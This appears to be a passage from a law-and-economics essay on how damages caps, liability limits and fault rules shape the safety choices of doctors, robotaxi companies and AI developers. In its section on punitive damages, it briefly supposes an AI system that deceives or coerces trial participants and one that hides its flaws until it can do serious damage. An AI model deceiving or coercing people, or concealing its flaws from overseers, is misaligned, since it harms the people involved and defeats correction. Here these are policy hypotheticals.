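Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, reviewed 37 studies and concluded that greater liability wasn't generally associated with better care. Of the 12 that used measures such as patient safety events, seven found no link and five found a link in some of their analyses. In an accompanying editorial, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), Sage and Underhill warned that the review may have hidden real effects by mixing changes in the law with cruder measures of risk, such as premiums.

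Courtemanche and Garuccio also conclude that caps don't generally harm patients. But outside childbirth, they list two studies that found worse outcomes after caps, one by Zabinski and Black and one by the economist Anca Cotet, who found more deaths from medical and surgical complications. Most of the remaining results are null, which, as they acknowledge, can mean either that caps had no effect or that the data were too noisy to detect one. The evidence that caps are harmless is therefore weaker than their conclusion suggests. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members have an interest in the answer, funded the review, while Needleman was arguing for a higher cap.

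### Patients who cannot sue

A cap only weakens the threat of a lawsuit, so a rule that bars lawsuits entirely should have a larger effect. In the US, active-duty service members can't sue over careless treatment at a military hospital, but their family members can, and so can anyone treated at a civilian hospital. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) compared these groups. To separate the effect of the law from patients' choice of hospital, it used the closure of military hospitals, which forced some patients to move to civilian ones.

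Frakes and Gruber found suggestive evidence that military doctors spent about 5% less on inpatients who couldn't sue, partly because they ordered fewer diagnostic tests. They found no measurable harm to the patients, which counts strongly against the view that fear of lawsuits keeps patients safe. But military doctors still have superiors, professional standards and a salary that doesn't depend on how many patients they treat. A company that escaped liability might have fewer reasons to be careful.

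### Caesareans and the deep-pockets rule

Childbirth gives researchers far more cases to study. Currie and MacLeod (2006), in *First Do No Harm?*, analysed about 2.4 million births between 1989 and 2001 in states that changed their injury laws. They compared births in the same counties before and after each change, allowing for different trends in each state.

They also studied reforms of joint and several liability, the "deep pockets" rule that lets a victim collect the whole award from any one of several injurers, even one only slightly to blame. The reforms typically protected defendants who were less than half responsible. The ranges below are approximate 95% intervals calculated from the study's standard errors.

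| | Caesareans | Preventable complications |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate | 21.7% | 26.5% |
| Change after a cap on noneconomic damages | up 1.2 points (0.5 to 1.9) | up 1.6 points (0.2 to 3.0) |
| Change after joint-liability reform | down 1.7 points (0.8 to 2.7) | down 3.5 points (1.5 to 5.5) |

Neither reform affected newborns' scores on a standard health check or complications that doctors can't prevent, such as a breech position. That makes it more likely that the law changed how doctors behaved rather than which mothers they saw.

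Doctors operate more when they have less to fear from a lawsuit, and time and fees may explain why. Currie and MacLeod point out that a caesarean takes less time than many natural births and earns the doctor about twice the fee. Suppose that for a borderline patient, doctors make a harmful error in 6% of caesareans and 4% of natural births, and that each error costs the doctor the equivalent of $10,000 in time and reputation. The expected cost is $600 for the caesarean and $400 for the natural birth, so liability favours the natural birth by $200. If a cap halves the cost of an error, that advantage falls to $100, and the higher fee is more likely to outweigh it. Joint-liability reform has the opposite effect if it makes doctors answer for more of their own mistakes and fewer of other people's.

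The result for caps is fragile, though. It disappeared when Currie and MacLeod tested each reform separately. Only eight states changed their caps in those years, and two of them, Illinois and Ohio, changed the joint-liability rule on the same day, which makes the effects hard to separate. Courtemanche and Garuccio list five later studies that found no effect of caps on caesareans in their main sample or an important part of it, although two of those found fewer caesareans among lower-risk mothers.

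A study of military births supports Currie and MacLeod's finding. In *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices*, Frakes and Gruber found that doctors performed more caesareans on mothers who couldn't sue. Military doctors don't earn a fee for each operation, so saving time may explain the extra caesareans better than money does.

The finding on joint liability has held up better. Courtemanche and Garuccio count six results in which birth outcomes improved after joint-liability reform, three that showed no effect and none in which outcomes worsened. Iizuka (2013), in *Does Higher Malpractice Pressure Deter Medical Errors?*, also found that greater liability pressure reduced preventable complications in four obstetric and gynaecological procedures. Doctors seem to respond more reliably to a rule that ties liability to their own conduct than to a change in the size of awards.

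### Fewer accidental deaths

In *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, Rubin and Shepherd (2007) looked beyond medicine, comparing states' death rates from accidents such as falls, poisonings and drownings between 1981 and 2000, as the states adopted eight kinds of reform. Caps on noneconomic damages were associated with about 3.5% fewer deaths, or 333 fewer in the year 2000 (95% confidence interval 96 to 577). Rules that subtract a victim's insurance payments from the award were associated with 4.7% more deaths. Rubin and Shepherd estimated that all the reforms together were associated with a net reduction of about 24,000 deaths over the whole period.

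Less liability could save lives if it makes useful products and services cheaper or easier to get. Rubin and Shepherd note that many of the people and companies Americans sue, such as doctors and makers of medicines or safety equipment, mostly reduce risk. They cite research that found the number of emergency doctors grew about 11.5% more after reforms that directly limited awards. People might also take more care if they expect less compensation.

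These mechanisms are plausible, but the estimates are shaky. When Rubin and Shepherd let each state follow its own trend, the effect of caps shrank to about 2% and was no longer significant at the usual 5% level. The same happened when they included motor vehicle deaths, which make up about half of all accidental deaths and are the most relevant to robotaxis.

The results for other reforms give more reason to doubt these estimates. Limits on the interest that victims can claim for the time before they are paid were associated with 4.9% fewer deaths, a bigger effect than that of caps. Such a minor rule seems unlikely to prevent so many falls and drownings. Rubin and Shepherd also tried to isolate the effect of each reform by using the share of Republicans in the legislature and the number of people in legal jobs. By that method, the interest rule alone cut accidental deaths by 58%, which isn't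 believable. Their estimates probably reflect other differences between states. Viscusi (2012), in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, cites the 24,000 figure as evidence that lower liability makes people safer, but the figure is too uncertain to support that claim.

### Why the results conflict

A cap on pain-and-suffering awards may hardly change what a careless doctor pays. Malpractice insurers usually set premiums by specialty and area, not by the doctor's own record, and Engstrom reports that only about 2% of negligently injured patients sue.

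Doctors still dread being sued, because a case takes time, causes stress and can damage their reputation. Any payment also goes into a national database that hospitals can search. Currie and MacLeod therefore expect caps to work mainly by reducing the number of suits. But Sage and Underhill point out that doctors often don't know how their state's law differs from the law elsewhere. A doctor in a state with a cap may therefore be just as afraid as one in a state without a cap.

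Opposite effects of caps can also cancel out. Courtemanche and Garuccio find that caps often increase the supply of doctors. If each doctor becomes slightly less careful but more patients can see one, the overall death rate might not change.

Some of the disagreement is probably statistical. States often pass several reforms at once, and a study of one can pick up the effects of another. Many older studies also compared states that adopted a cap with states that already had one. If the effect of a cap grows over time, as Zabinski and Black found, this comparison can give the wrong answer. Courtemanche and Garuccio say that few studies have corrected for the problem.

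### More harm or different victims?

None of these results shows that injurers chose a worse harm because it was cheaper. A hospital that cuts safety checks after a cap may injure more people of every kind, which is the ordinary effect of low payments. Showing that injurers shifted toward the cheaper harm would require evidence that harm increased most where the cap reduced payments most.

If caps reduce payments for deaths more than for severe injuries, as in the example of the child, an injurer that minimised payments would let deaths rise relative to severe injuries. Hospitals had the opposite pattern, with an increase in injuries but not in deaths. Zabinski and Black thought that most of the extra mistakes were not serious enough to kill anyone.

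The research on births comes closer, because a caesarean and a natural birth carry different risks. But Currie and MacLeod's model assumes that a change in the law changes the cost of an error equally for both procedures. In the model, doctors take more risk because liability no longer outweighs the time and money they gain by operating. Their behavior resembles that of the company that wouldn't buy the $50 sensor, rather than that of the car that swerved because a death was cheaper than an injury.

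Hospital records could provide a better test. A cap takes a larger share of the award from a retired patient than from a well-paid worker with the same injury. If hospitals respond to that difference, preventable injuries should rise more among retired patients than among well-paid workers after a cap, relative to the same groups in states without one. A null result wouldn't rule out an effect on robotaxis, though, because a surgeon has little opportunity to choose which patient to injure.

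### From doctors to fleets

A robotaxi company has stronger reasons than a doctor to respond to damages. Courtemanche and Garuccio cite a survey in which 31% of American doctors had ever faced a malpractice suit, so most have no personal experience of what an injury costs. A company with a large fleet can face enough claims to forecast their cost. It may pay many of those claims itself, or buy insurance at a price that reflects its own record. It can also change every car's behaviour with one software update, whereas the decline in hospital safety was gradual.

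There is some evidence that companies respond to liability. Viscusi and Joni Hersch studied 29 product liability lawsuits and found that awards lowered the share prices of the companies that lost. Viscusi and Michael Moore found that companies facing higher liability costs spent more on developing products, but those facing very high costs spent less. Viscusi warns that cause and effect are hard to separate here. If robotaxis turn out to be safer than human drivers, liability high enough to keep them off the road could lead to more deaths. Rubin and Shepherd make a similar argument about medicines.

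Research on human drivers is only a rough guide to how companies with autonomous cars would behave. A driver risks being hurt in a crash, so even one who pays no damages has a good reason to avoid it, while a company that sends out an empty car doesn't share that risk. Some places replaced lawsuits over car accidents with no-fault insurance, which made careless driving cheaper. According to Engstrom, some researchers found a marked increase in deaths in New Zealand and Quebec, while others found no effect in US states.

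Comparing states may also reveal very little if a company uses the same driving policy everywhere. Suppose a tenth of its claim costs arise in a state that adopts a cap, and the cap cuts payments there by 31%. The company's total payments fall by only about 3%, so it may not change the policy at all. If it does change the policy, its cars change in every state at once, and the comparison shows no difference. Rubin and Shepherd note a similar problem with medicines, whose makers set prices nationally. A cap in several of the company's largest markets could therefore make its cars less careful in states that never adopted one.

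A company could instead give its cars different harm weights in each state. A cap would then have its full effect in the state that adopted it, but the effect would be easier to detect. If the same model of car consistently gave pedestrians less room on the capped side of a state line, on similar roads with the same traffic rules, that would be strong evidence that damages had influenced its software.

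## Do limits on total liability favour rare disasters?

A cap on damages for pain and suffering usually applies to each victim separately, so a company that hurts ten people still pays about ten times as much as one that hurts a single person. But if the law limits the total for one accident, each further victim costs the company nothing once the claims reach the limit. A company with few assets is in much the same position, because it can't pay more than it has. Both companies may have a reason to prefer a small chance of a disaster to a larger chance of an ordinary accident, even when the small chance of a disaster is worse for everyone else.

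### A $100 million limit

Suppose a law limits a robotaxi company's liability to $100 million per event, and the company must update its driving software. Option A is to update every car overnight, with a 0.1% chance that a hidden fault affects the whole fleet and causes $1 billion of harm. Option B is to try the update on a few cars first. That would expose the fault before it spread, but the other cars would run the old software for longer, with a 1% chance of an accident that causes $50 million of harm.

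| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.1% chance of $1 billion of harm | 1% chance of $50 million of harm |
| Expected cost to society | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| Company's expected payment | $0.1 million | $0.5 million |

The company prefers option A because it would pay for all of the harm from the smaller accident but only a tenth of the harm from the disaster. Option A saves the company $400,000 and costs society an extra $500,000. With these amounts of harm, the company makes the wrong choice whenever the chance of the disaster is between 0.05% and 0.5%.

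A limit can't distort a choice between two accidents that both stay below it, and a crash involving one car will rarely cause $100 million of harm. The danger comes when many cars or software agents cause harm together, for example after a bad update or a successful hack. How much the company owes then depends on what the law counts as one event. If a fault causes 200 crashes in an hour and each is a separate event, the company may have to pay for all of them in full. If they are all one event, it owes at most $100 million, so once its cars have done that much harm, stopping them would not reduce the damages it owes.

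### Injurers who cannot pay

Even without such a law, a company's liability is in practice limited to roughly its assets and insurance. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses "judgment-proof" injurers, who can't pay in full for the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. He may therefore take too little care, or take up an activity that he should avoid. In Shavell's example, an electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of losses, because the company can lose only the $100 million.

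Negligence rules reduce the problem, since a careful injurer owes nothing. Suppose a company has a 1% chance of causing a $1 billion accident and could halve that chance by spending $2 million. The precaution is worth $5 million to society. If the company has $300 million and is strictly liable, the precaution saves it only 0.5% of $300 million, or $1.5 million, so the company won't take it. Under negligence, the precaution saves the company its whole expected payment of $3 million, so it is worth taking. But a company with less than $200 million would skip the precaution under either rule.

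A judgment-proof injurer also has little reason to buy liability insurance. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that he would otherwise leave to his victims. Governments can make insurance compulsory, but according to *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005), this tends to improve care only when insurers can observe how careful the injurer is.

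Another remedy is to require a minimum level of assets. That would exclude some companies that ought to operate, such as the owner of a chemical plant that could cause millions of dollars of harm but has an expected cost of only $100,000.

A large technology company can pay for almost any crash. But it could limit what it has to pay by putting its robotaxis in a subsidiary with few assets, because courts seldom make shareholders pay a company's debts. One remedy Shavell considers is to extend liability to others, such as a parent company, who have assets and can control what the injurer does.

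Software agents could become judgment-proof too. Arbel and colleagues propose companies called A-corps, which humans would own and AIs would run. An A-corp would hold property and use it to pay damages, and its owners could also be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. Arbel and colleagues expect the AIs to take precautions because the AIs would need the A-corp's money and computing power for their goals. But an A-corp with only $50,000 would have no more financial reason to avoid causing $10 million in harm than to avoid causing $50,000.

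### Oil wells in Texas

Some of the best evidence that judgment-proof companies respond to liability comes from the Texas oil and gas industry. A company should plug a well it has finished with, because an open well can pollute groundwater. Before 2002, a small company could go bankrupt instead and leave the state with an "orphan" well. In 2001, Texas passed a law requiring every operator to have a bond, a guarantee that someone else would pay up to a set amount if the operator didn't. Until then, the state had only a partial requirement, dating from 1991. Operators had to comply with the new law when they renewed their annual licences between March 2002 and February 2003.

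*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studied what happened next. The results below come from its online appendix.

| | All companies | Smallest 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Orphan wells per lease, among companies leaving the industry | down 65% | down 76% |
| Violations of water protection rules per lease | down 25% | down 33% |
| Blowouts per active drilling rig | down 69% | not measured |

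An estimated 28% of the smallest fifth of drillers left the industry in the year the rule took effect, up from about 17% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the rate stayed at about 7%. Bond issuers and insurers charged according to a driller's finances and safety record, and the drillers with the worst environmental records left the industry, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records.

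Large drillers, which could already pay for their damage, showed no meaningful change in water violations. That makes it less likely that some other event, such as a change in oil prices, explains the improvement among small ones. The evidence on blowouts is weaker, because Boomhower couldn't reliably match them to individual companies and the fall shrinks to 51% in a comparison with Louisiana, which had no such rule. Both estimates also count everything after June 2001 as after the change, although the universal bond requirement didn't take effect until March 2002. Companies may have improved early to get a better price, but it is harder to be sure the rule caused those early gains.

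The study shows that small companies did less damage when they could no longer avoid liability so easily. It doesn't show that any of them had chosen a rare disaster over a likelier but smaller accident, and most of the harm it measured was routine.

Bonds are often much smaller than the cost of plugging a well and cleaning up the site, so a bankrupt company can still leave much of the bill to others. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* describes Remnant, an oil company that arrived in New Mexico in 2015, filed for bankruptcy within four years and left 401 wells, only a few of them still pumping. *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars* (Cowan, 2026) reports that the bill for plugging and cleaning up orphan wells in Texas had reached a record $202 million by May 2026. A small bond can still change behaviour if the issuer refuses to cover reckless drillers, but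 taxpayers bear most of the cost when many companies go bankrupt together.

### The nuclear limit

The Price-Anderson Act has limited total liability for each American nuclear accident since 1957. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the current limit at about $16.3 billion. The owner of each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the rest equally, up to about $166 million per reactor. Congress would decide whether to pay for damage above the limit.

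The sharing may weaken incentives even more than the limit does. Wherever an accident happens, a company with one reactor pays about one cent of each dollar of damage between $500 million and $16.3 billion, and nothing above that. A $15 billion accident at its own plant would therefore add no more to its liability than the same accident at a competitor's plant, apart from any rise in its insurance premium. The average premium is about $1.5 million a year per site, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

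Critics call the limit a subsidy, because the companies don't have to insure against the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster has cost more than $90 billion in damages to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar accident at three American reactors would be limited to $47.8 billion.

Supporters of the limit reply that victims get money quickly and reliably. After a severe release of radiation, the companies have to give up most of their legal defences. During the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had to leave their homes. That accident cost the insurers about $71 million, and no American nuclear accident has exceeded the first layer of insurance. The industry also says that nobody would build new reactors without the limit.

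Nobody knows how large the subsidy is. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, estimated it at $60 million per reactor per year before 1982. The economist Anthony Heyes recalls in *Regulation* (2002) that he and a colleague corrected an error in Dubin and Rothwell's method, which cut the estimates by a factor of about ten. But he considers both sets of figures unreliable, because the method infers the risk of a catastrophe from the premiums for smaller accidents. That assumes insurers know how likely a catastrophe is, and Heyes thinks they don't. His own range is 0.5 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, the top of which was several times the price Americans then paid for electricity.

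Heyes expects the liability limit to make operators less careful, but he found little or no hard evidence of this. An operator that has a meltdown also loses its plant and its reputation, though these losses would be far less than the $100 billion of harm that the worst accident might do. Safety regulators could make up for the weaker incentive. Heyes is sceptical that they do, partly because of testimony in a Canadian court case that a regulated utility still had discretion over safety and considered the cost of it.

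The US government covers all accident liability for the contractors that run its own nuclear facilities, but it can fine them for breaking safety rules and prosecute managers who knowingly break them. If such penalties are large enough and inspectors catch most violations, a company can have good reasons to be careful even though it pays no damages.

### Limits in Germany and the EU

Germany already has a limit on liability per event that applies to autonomous vehicles. A vehicle's keeper is strictly liable for the harm it does on the road, and the keeper of a robotaxi would normally be its deployer. According to the German parliament's research service, Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2026), only an outside force such as a natural disaster excuses the keeper, and errors by the automation usually don't qualify.

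Section 12 of the Road Traffic Act limits what the keeper owes for all the deaths and injuries in one event to €5 million for an ordinary car, or €10 million if automated or autonomous driving caused the harm. For property damage, the limits are €1 million and €2 million. Three pedestrians who each needed €4 million of care would exceed the higher limit for injuries, and a fourth would add nothing to what the keeper owes. In commercial passenger transport, however, when more than eight passengers are killed or injured, the limit rises by €600,000 for each additional one.

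These limits don't apply to claims under the German Civil Code, for which the victim has to prove fault. A deployer that knowingly sends out cars with a dangerous defect can therefore owe the full amount. The limits mainly protect careful deployers, which would owe nothing under an ordinary negligence rule. But fault can be hard to prove when the cause of a crash lies deep inside complex software, so a careless deployer might pay no more than a careful one.

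A 1985 directive also let EU countries limit the total that a maker owed for deaths and injuries caused by identical products with the same defect. Germany set its limit at €85 million, Spain at about €63 million and Portugal at €50 million. This kind of limit is broader than a limit per event, because crashes months apart count towards the same total. Once claims reached the limit, the maker would owe nothing more under these rules for leaving the defect in its cars, although it might still be liable for carelessness.

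The replacement, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, gives countries no such option, and it expressly treats software as a product. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, while older ones stay under the old rules. The change doesn't affect the German road-traffic limits, because those apply to the vehicle's keeper rather than its maker. But under the new rules, a deployer that builds its own driving system can face unlimited strict liability if a victim proves that the system was defective.

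### Shields for AI developers

Of the American proposals to reduce AI developers' liability, the one most likely to favour disasters is an Illinois bill, SB 3444 (2026). It proposed to protect developers of the most expensive AI models from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage. The protection would apply only if the developer had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill, partly to avoid having different rules in each state, and Anthropic opposed it.

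An exemption for disasters distorts choices more than a limit does. Under the $100 million limit, the robotaxi company expected to pay $100,000 for option A. The company would expect to pay nothing if the same exemption applied to it and the $1 billion of harm were property damage. It could owe more for $990 million of damage than for $1 billion. The exception for recklessness helps, but a developer can take too little care without being reckless.

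A federal bill, the RISE Act of 2025, takes a narrower approach. It would protect developers from liability for harm that occurs when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their tools, provided that the developers publish technical information about their systems and haven't acted recklessly. Its supporters argue that professionals already have a duty to check their tools and can do this only if they know the tools' limits. The protection doesn't depend on the size of the harm, so it doesn't particularly favour disasters.

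Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary scheme in which government-authorised private bodies would certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims over users' misuse of their systems. Ball thinks AI changes too fast for an ordinary government regulator, and wants several private bodies to compete and try different methods. Certifiers might lower their standards to win customers, so the plan includes safeguards against this. The plan doesn't cover self-driving cars, for which Ball tentatively considers existing law good enough.

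Like the nuclear system, the plan relies on safety rules to provide protection that liability would otherwise provide. Suppose a certified developer can afford to reduce only one of two risks: that its agent will malfunction and damage a customer's systems, or that a criminal will use the agent to attack a hospital. The developer would still have to pay for the malfunction but not for the attack, so once it had met its certificate's requirements, it would have a financial reason to work on preventing the malfunction, even if the attack would be far worse. The plan therefore depends on certifiers demanding enough protection against misuse, which is presumably why Ball wants a higher standard than the law now sets.

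### Charging for disasters in advance

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, wants to increase developers' liability instead. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he notes that some AI disasters would be too large for any company or insurer to pay for, and that in the worst case nobody would be left to sue. He would therefore have courts award punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal a risk of such a disaster.

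In one of Weil's examples, an AI system running a clinical trial can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part. Some of them fall ill. The developer can afford to compensate them, but the accident shows that the developer released a system that would deceive and coerce people. A more capable system with the same flaw could do far more harm. Weil wants the developer to pay for that risk as well as for the injuries.

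The same idea could correct the choice between options A and B. Suppose the hidden fault in option A also has a 1% chance of causing a minor accident, and a court adds $90 million in punitive damages when it does. That raises the company's expected payment by $900,000 to $1 million, which equals option A's expected harm to society, before counting compensation for the minor accident. The company now prefers option B. Polinsky and Shavell make a similar case for punitive damages when injurers often escape liability, but here the company escapes because the harm is too large for it to pay for.

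The $90 million figure would be hard to choose, because a jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. An estimate ten times too high would make the award ten times too high, and expert witnesses would probably disagree by at least a factor of ten. But ignoring the risk amounts to valuing it at zero, which is also a bad estimate.

American law is another obstacle. Courts normally require egregious conduct for punitive damages, and Weil would remove that requirement. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the minor accident caused $1 million of harm, the $90 million award would be far above that ratio. The court has sometimes considered the harm that a defendant's conduct could have caused, which helps Weil's case. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007),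 it barred juries from punishing a defendant for harming people who weren't part of the lawsuit. Legislation could remove the requirement of egregious conduct, but not the constitutional limits.

The proposal also works only if smaller accidents come first and have the same cause as the disaster. If an AI system hid its flaws until it could do serious damage, courts would have no earlier case to punish. A developer might also prevent the small accidents without making a disaster any less likely. For example, it could train its system not to deceive patients in clinical trials but leave the system just as willing to deceive people elsewhere.

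Finally, a developer can't pay more in punitive damages than it has. If the minor accident in option A had only a 0.5% chance of happening, the award would have to be $180 million. A developer with $100 million would treat that as $100 million, so option A would again look cheaper to it than it really is. Weil would therefore also require developers to carry liability insurance.

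## Can avoiding blame lead to more harm?

A company that wants its cars to hurt as few people as possible may design them differently from one that wants to avoid blame. Under negligence law, a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing, however badly its car hurts someone. A manoeuvre that looks reasonable to a court may therefore cost the company less than one that would hurt fewer people.

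### Just inside the standard

Suppose a cyclist runs a red light in front of a robotaxi. The car can brake in its lane, or it can brake and swerve into an empty parked van. A court would blame the cyclist for his own injuries either way, but it would make the robotaxi company pay for damage to the van. The probabilities and the repair bill are invented, and a death costs society $14.2 million, as in the earlier examples.

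| | Brake in lane | Brake and swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's risk of death | 30% | 5% |
| Damage to the van | none | $10,000 |
| Expected cost to society | $4.26 million | $720,000 |
| Company's payment | $0 | $10,000 |

Staying in lane saves the company $10,000 and costs society an extra $3.5 million. With these figures, swerving is worthwhile if it lowers the cyclist's risk of death by more than 0.07 percentage points.

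A court that applied Learned Hand's formula would remove this incentive. The swerve prevents $3.55 million of expected harm for $10,000, so failing to swerve would be careless, and the company would owe at least part of the cyclist's damages. The incentive remains if the court uses a cruder test, such as whether the car braked and kept to its lane, or if the family can't prove that a swerve would have worked. American courts also make allowances for drivers who face a sudden emergency they didn't create. Those allowances make less sense for a company that chose the car's response months earlier than for a person with one second to react.

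A company that programs its car to stay in lane has made a choice, just as it would by programming the car to swerve. Staying in lane still feels like allowing harm, while hitting the van feels like doing it, and many people think doing harm is worse. The common law makes a similar distinction, since it generally imposes no duty to rescue a stranger, but anyone who drives on a public road already owes care to the people nearby.

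Strict liability would give the company a reason to protect the cyclist even when he was at fault, whether it paid his family or the state. Under a negligence rule, the company's incentive depends heavily on what conduct the law counts as negligent, and the medical research suggests that injurers notice rules about their own conduct.

### A car that is never to blame

The best-known attempt to draw that line mathematically is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. All three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology. They point out that no car can guarantee it will never be in an accident, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't stop them from hitting it. They aim instead for a car that never causes an accident and can make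 up for other people's reasonable mistakes. They describe the model as one interpretation of the duty of care in tort law.

The model turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

1. Stay far enough back to avoid hitting the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on your right of way if someone else fails to give it.
4. Take care where you can't see well.
5. Avoid any crash that you can avoid without causing another.

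For the first rule, the safe following distance is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

or zero if that comes out negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case: the front car brakes as hard as b_max, while the rear car accelerates at a until it responds and then brakes only at b_min.

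Suppose both cars are driving at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is half a second, a is 2 m/s², b_min is 4 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s². The safe distance is then about 40 metres. If the gap shrinks below that, the rear car has half a second to respond and must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A rear car that fails to do this is responsible for any crash that follows.

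Who gets the blame depends on the assumptions. If the front car in this example can brake at 10 m/s², a safe gap would be 45 metres, so a car following at 40 metres could hit it and still be blameless. Raising b_max without limit would increase the required gap to 65 metres, because the rear car would have to treat every car ahead as stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this would make normal traffic impossible, and they want regulators to set the values.

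The same idea applies to pedestrians. A person standing on a residential street gets a margin of 50 centimetres, on the assumption that she needs half a second to react and accelerates at no more than 2 m/s². In another example, a pedestrian is waiting at a red light while a car approaches on green. The car must stop if she steps out while it still can. If she steps out too late for it to stop and it hits her, the car is not responsible, so it can approach at normal speed "without worrying about the pedestrian".

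A car that minimised harm might still slow down. If slowing near the crossing delays the car by two seconds and removes a one-in-20-million chance of a death, the reduction in risk is worth 71 cents to society, which is probably more than two seconds of a few people's time. A company that cared only about fault would have no reason to slow the car. RSS does allow the car to slow down, though. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe its rules as limits for extreme cases, and separate software chooses how the car drives within them.

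### How far the car may swerve

According to Mobileye, the fifth rule requires the car to veer into the next lane if something suddenly appears in its path, provided that this doesn't cause another collision. In *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, Shashua (2017), who runs Mobileye, adds that the car may break traffic laws to avoid a crash, for example by crossing a solid line.

But under the model, the car may not cause one crash to avoid another, even one that looks more severe. Taken literally, that rules out hitting the parked van to save the cyclist. Shashua excludes this because judgements of severity are subjective and can miss something important, such as a baby in the back seat of the other car. He says designers could allow such trades if society wanted them, and could assign responsibility for all the damage to whoever started the chain of events.

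The baby is a good reason not to swerve into an occupied car on a guess about who would be hurt, but a weaker reason to avoid hitting an empty van. An autonomous car can't always tell whether a van is empty, but it could weigh a small chance that someone is inside against a large chance of killing the cyclist.

Chris Gerdes, a Stanford engineer who has worked on the problem with Ford, gives a different argument for a similar rule in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023). He thinks the car should do everything physically possible to avoid hitting someone who breaks the rules, but without involving anyone else. People who drive lawfully can then expect that an autonomous car won't swerve into them to save someone who broke the law. This seems fair when swerving would injure another person, but the argument is weaker when it would only dent another car.

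Gerdes also predicts that a manufacturer whose car took one life to save five would probably face significant liability. If he is right, the law would in that case reward the choice that kills more people. He supports the rule on moral grounds as well. He notes that RSS doesn't explicitly cover unavoidable collisions, but the car will still respond in some way, even if nobody designed that response.

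Shashua calls it a misunderstanding that Mobileye designed the model to limit liability, and writes that human judgement includes "avoiding accidents and not merely avoiding blame". But blame was clearly one of his concerns. He called the ability to assign fault "the key" in Intel's announcement of the model. Xconomy's *Mobileye Sets Safety-Based Rules of the Road for Self-Driving Tech* (2018) quotes him as saying that technology suppliers and carmakers, not passengers, would be liable after an accident, so the industry needed a model that clarified blame. None of this shows that Mobileye's reason for banning trades between crashes was to save money.

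### Duties that someone can check

The main defence of RSS is that an outsider can check whether a car obeys it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want a fatality rate of one per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the human rate. Proving that rate with test drives would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and any change to the driving software would mean starting again. With RSS, a company can instead prove that its planning software follows the rules.

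The rules are provable partly because each one concerns only two road users at a time. The car works out how hard it must brake for each nearby road user, then obeys the strictest limit. If it also had a duty to speed up whenever someone approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time. Resolving such conflicts means considering every vehicle together, which takes more computing and a different kind of proof. A duty to choose the least harmful crash would raise the same difficulty.

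If every road user obeys the rules, no collisions happen. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover (a program that checks each step of a proof) to confirm this for one car following another. The proof doesn't cover lane changes or what happens when other drivers break the rules.

Shashua also reports that Mobileye compared the model with a US government study of 6 million crashes, grouped into 37 types, and found no case in which the model's assignment of blame conflicted with common sense. This is useful evidence that the model blames the right party, but it doesn't show that a car obeying the model would hurt the fewest people.

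Clear rules can also reduce caution. A company that doesn't know exactly how much care a court will require has good reason to take extra care, because falling slightly short means paying the whole award, while a company that knows the formula can do the minimum. But vague duties could make cars so cautious that they block traffic, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also wanted to avoid.

### Where the standard stands

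RSS was one of the sources for IEEE 2846, a standard that the engineering body IEEE published in 2022. The standard lists the minimum assumptions a car's safety model must make about other road users in certain situations. One of the people behind it called it a "minimum bar", according to Fierce Electronics' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars*. It doesn't cover errors in sensing and prediction, and IEEE warns that it doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system, so a company can meet the standard and still have an unsafe car.

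IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026) announces an amendment that adds situations and types of road user. The working group's eight voting companies include Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber, but not Mobileye. Mobileye says China's transport-technology industry alliance has approved a standard based directly on RSS.

The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is planning its own requirements for how autonomous cars behave. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants tests objective enough that a manufacturer can "know with certainty" whether its vehicle passes, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). He hopes to finish them before President Trump's term ends.

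### Computing reasonable care

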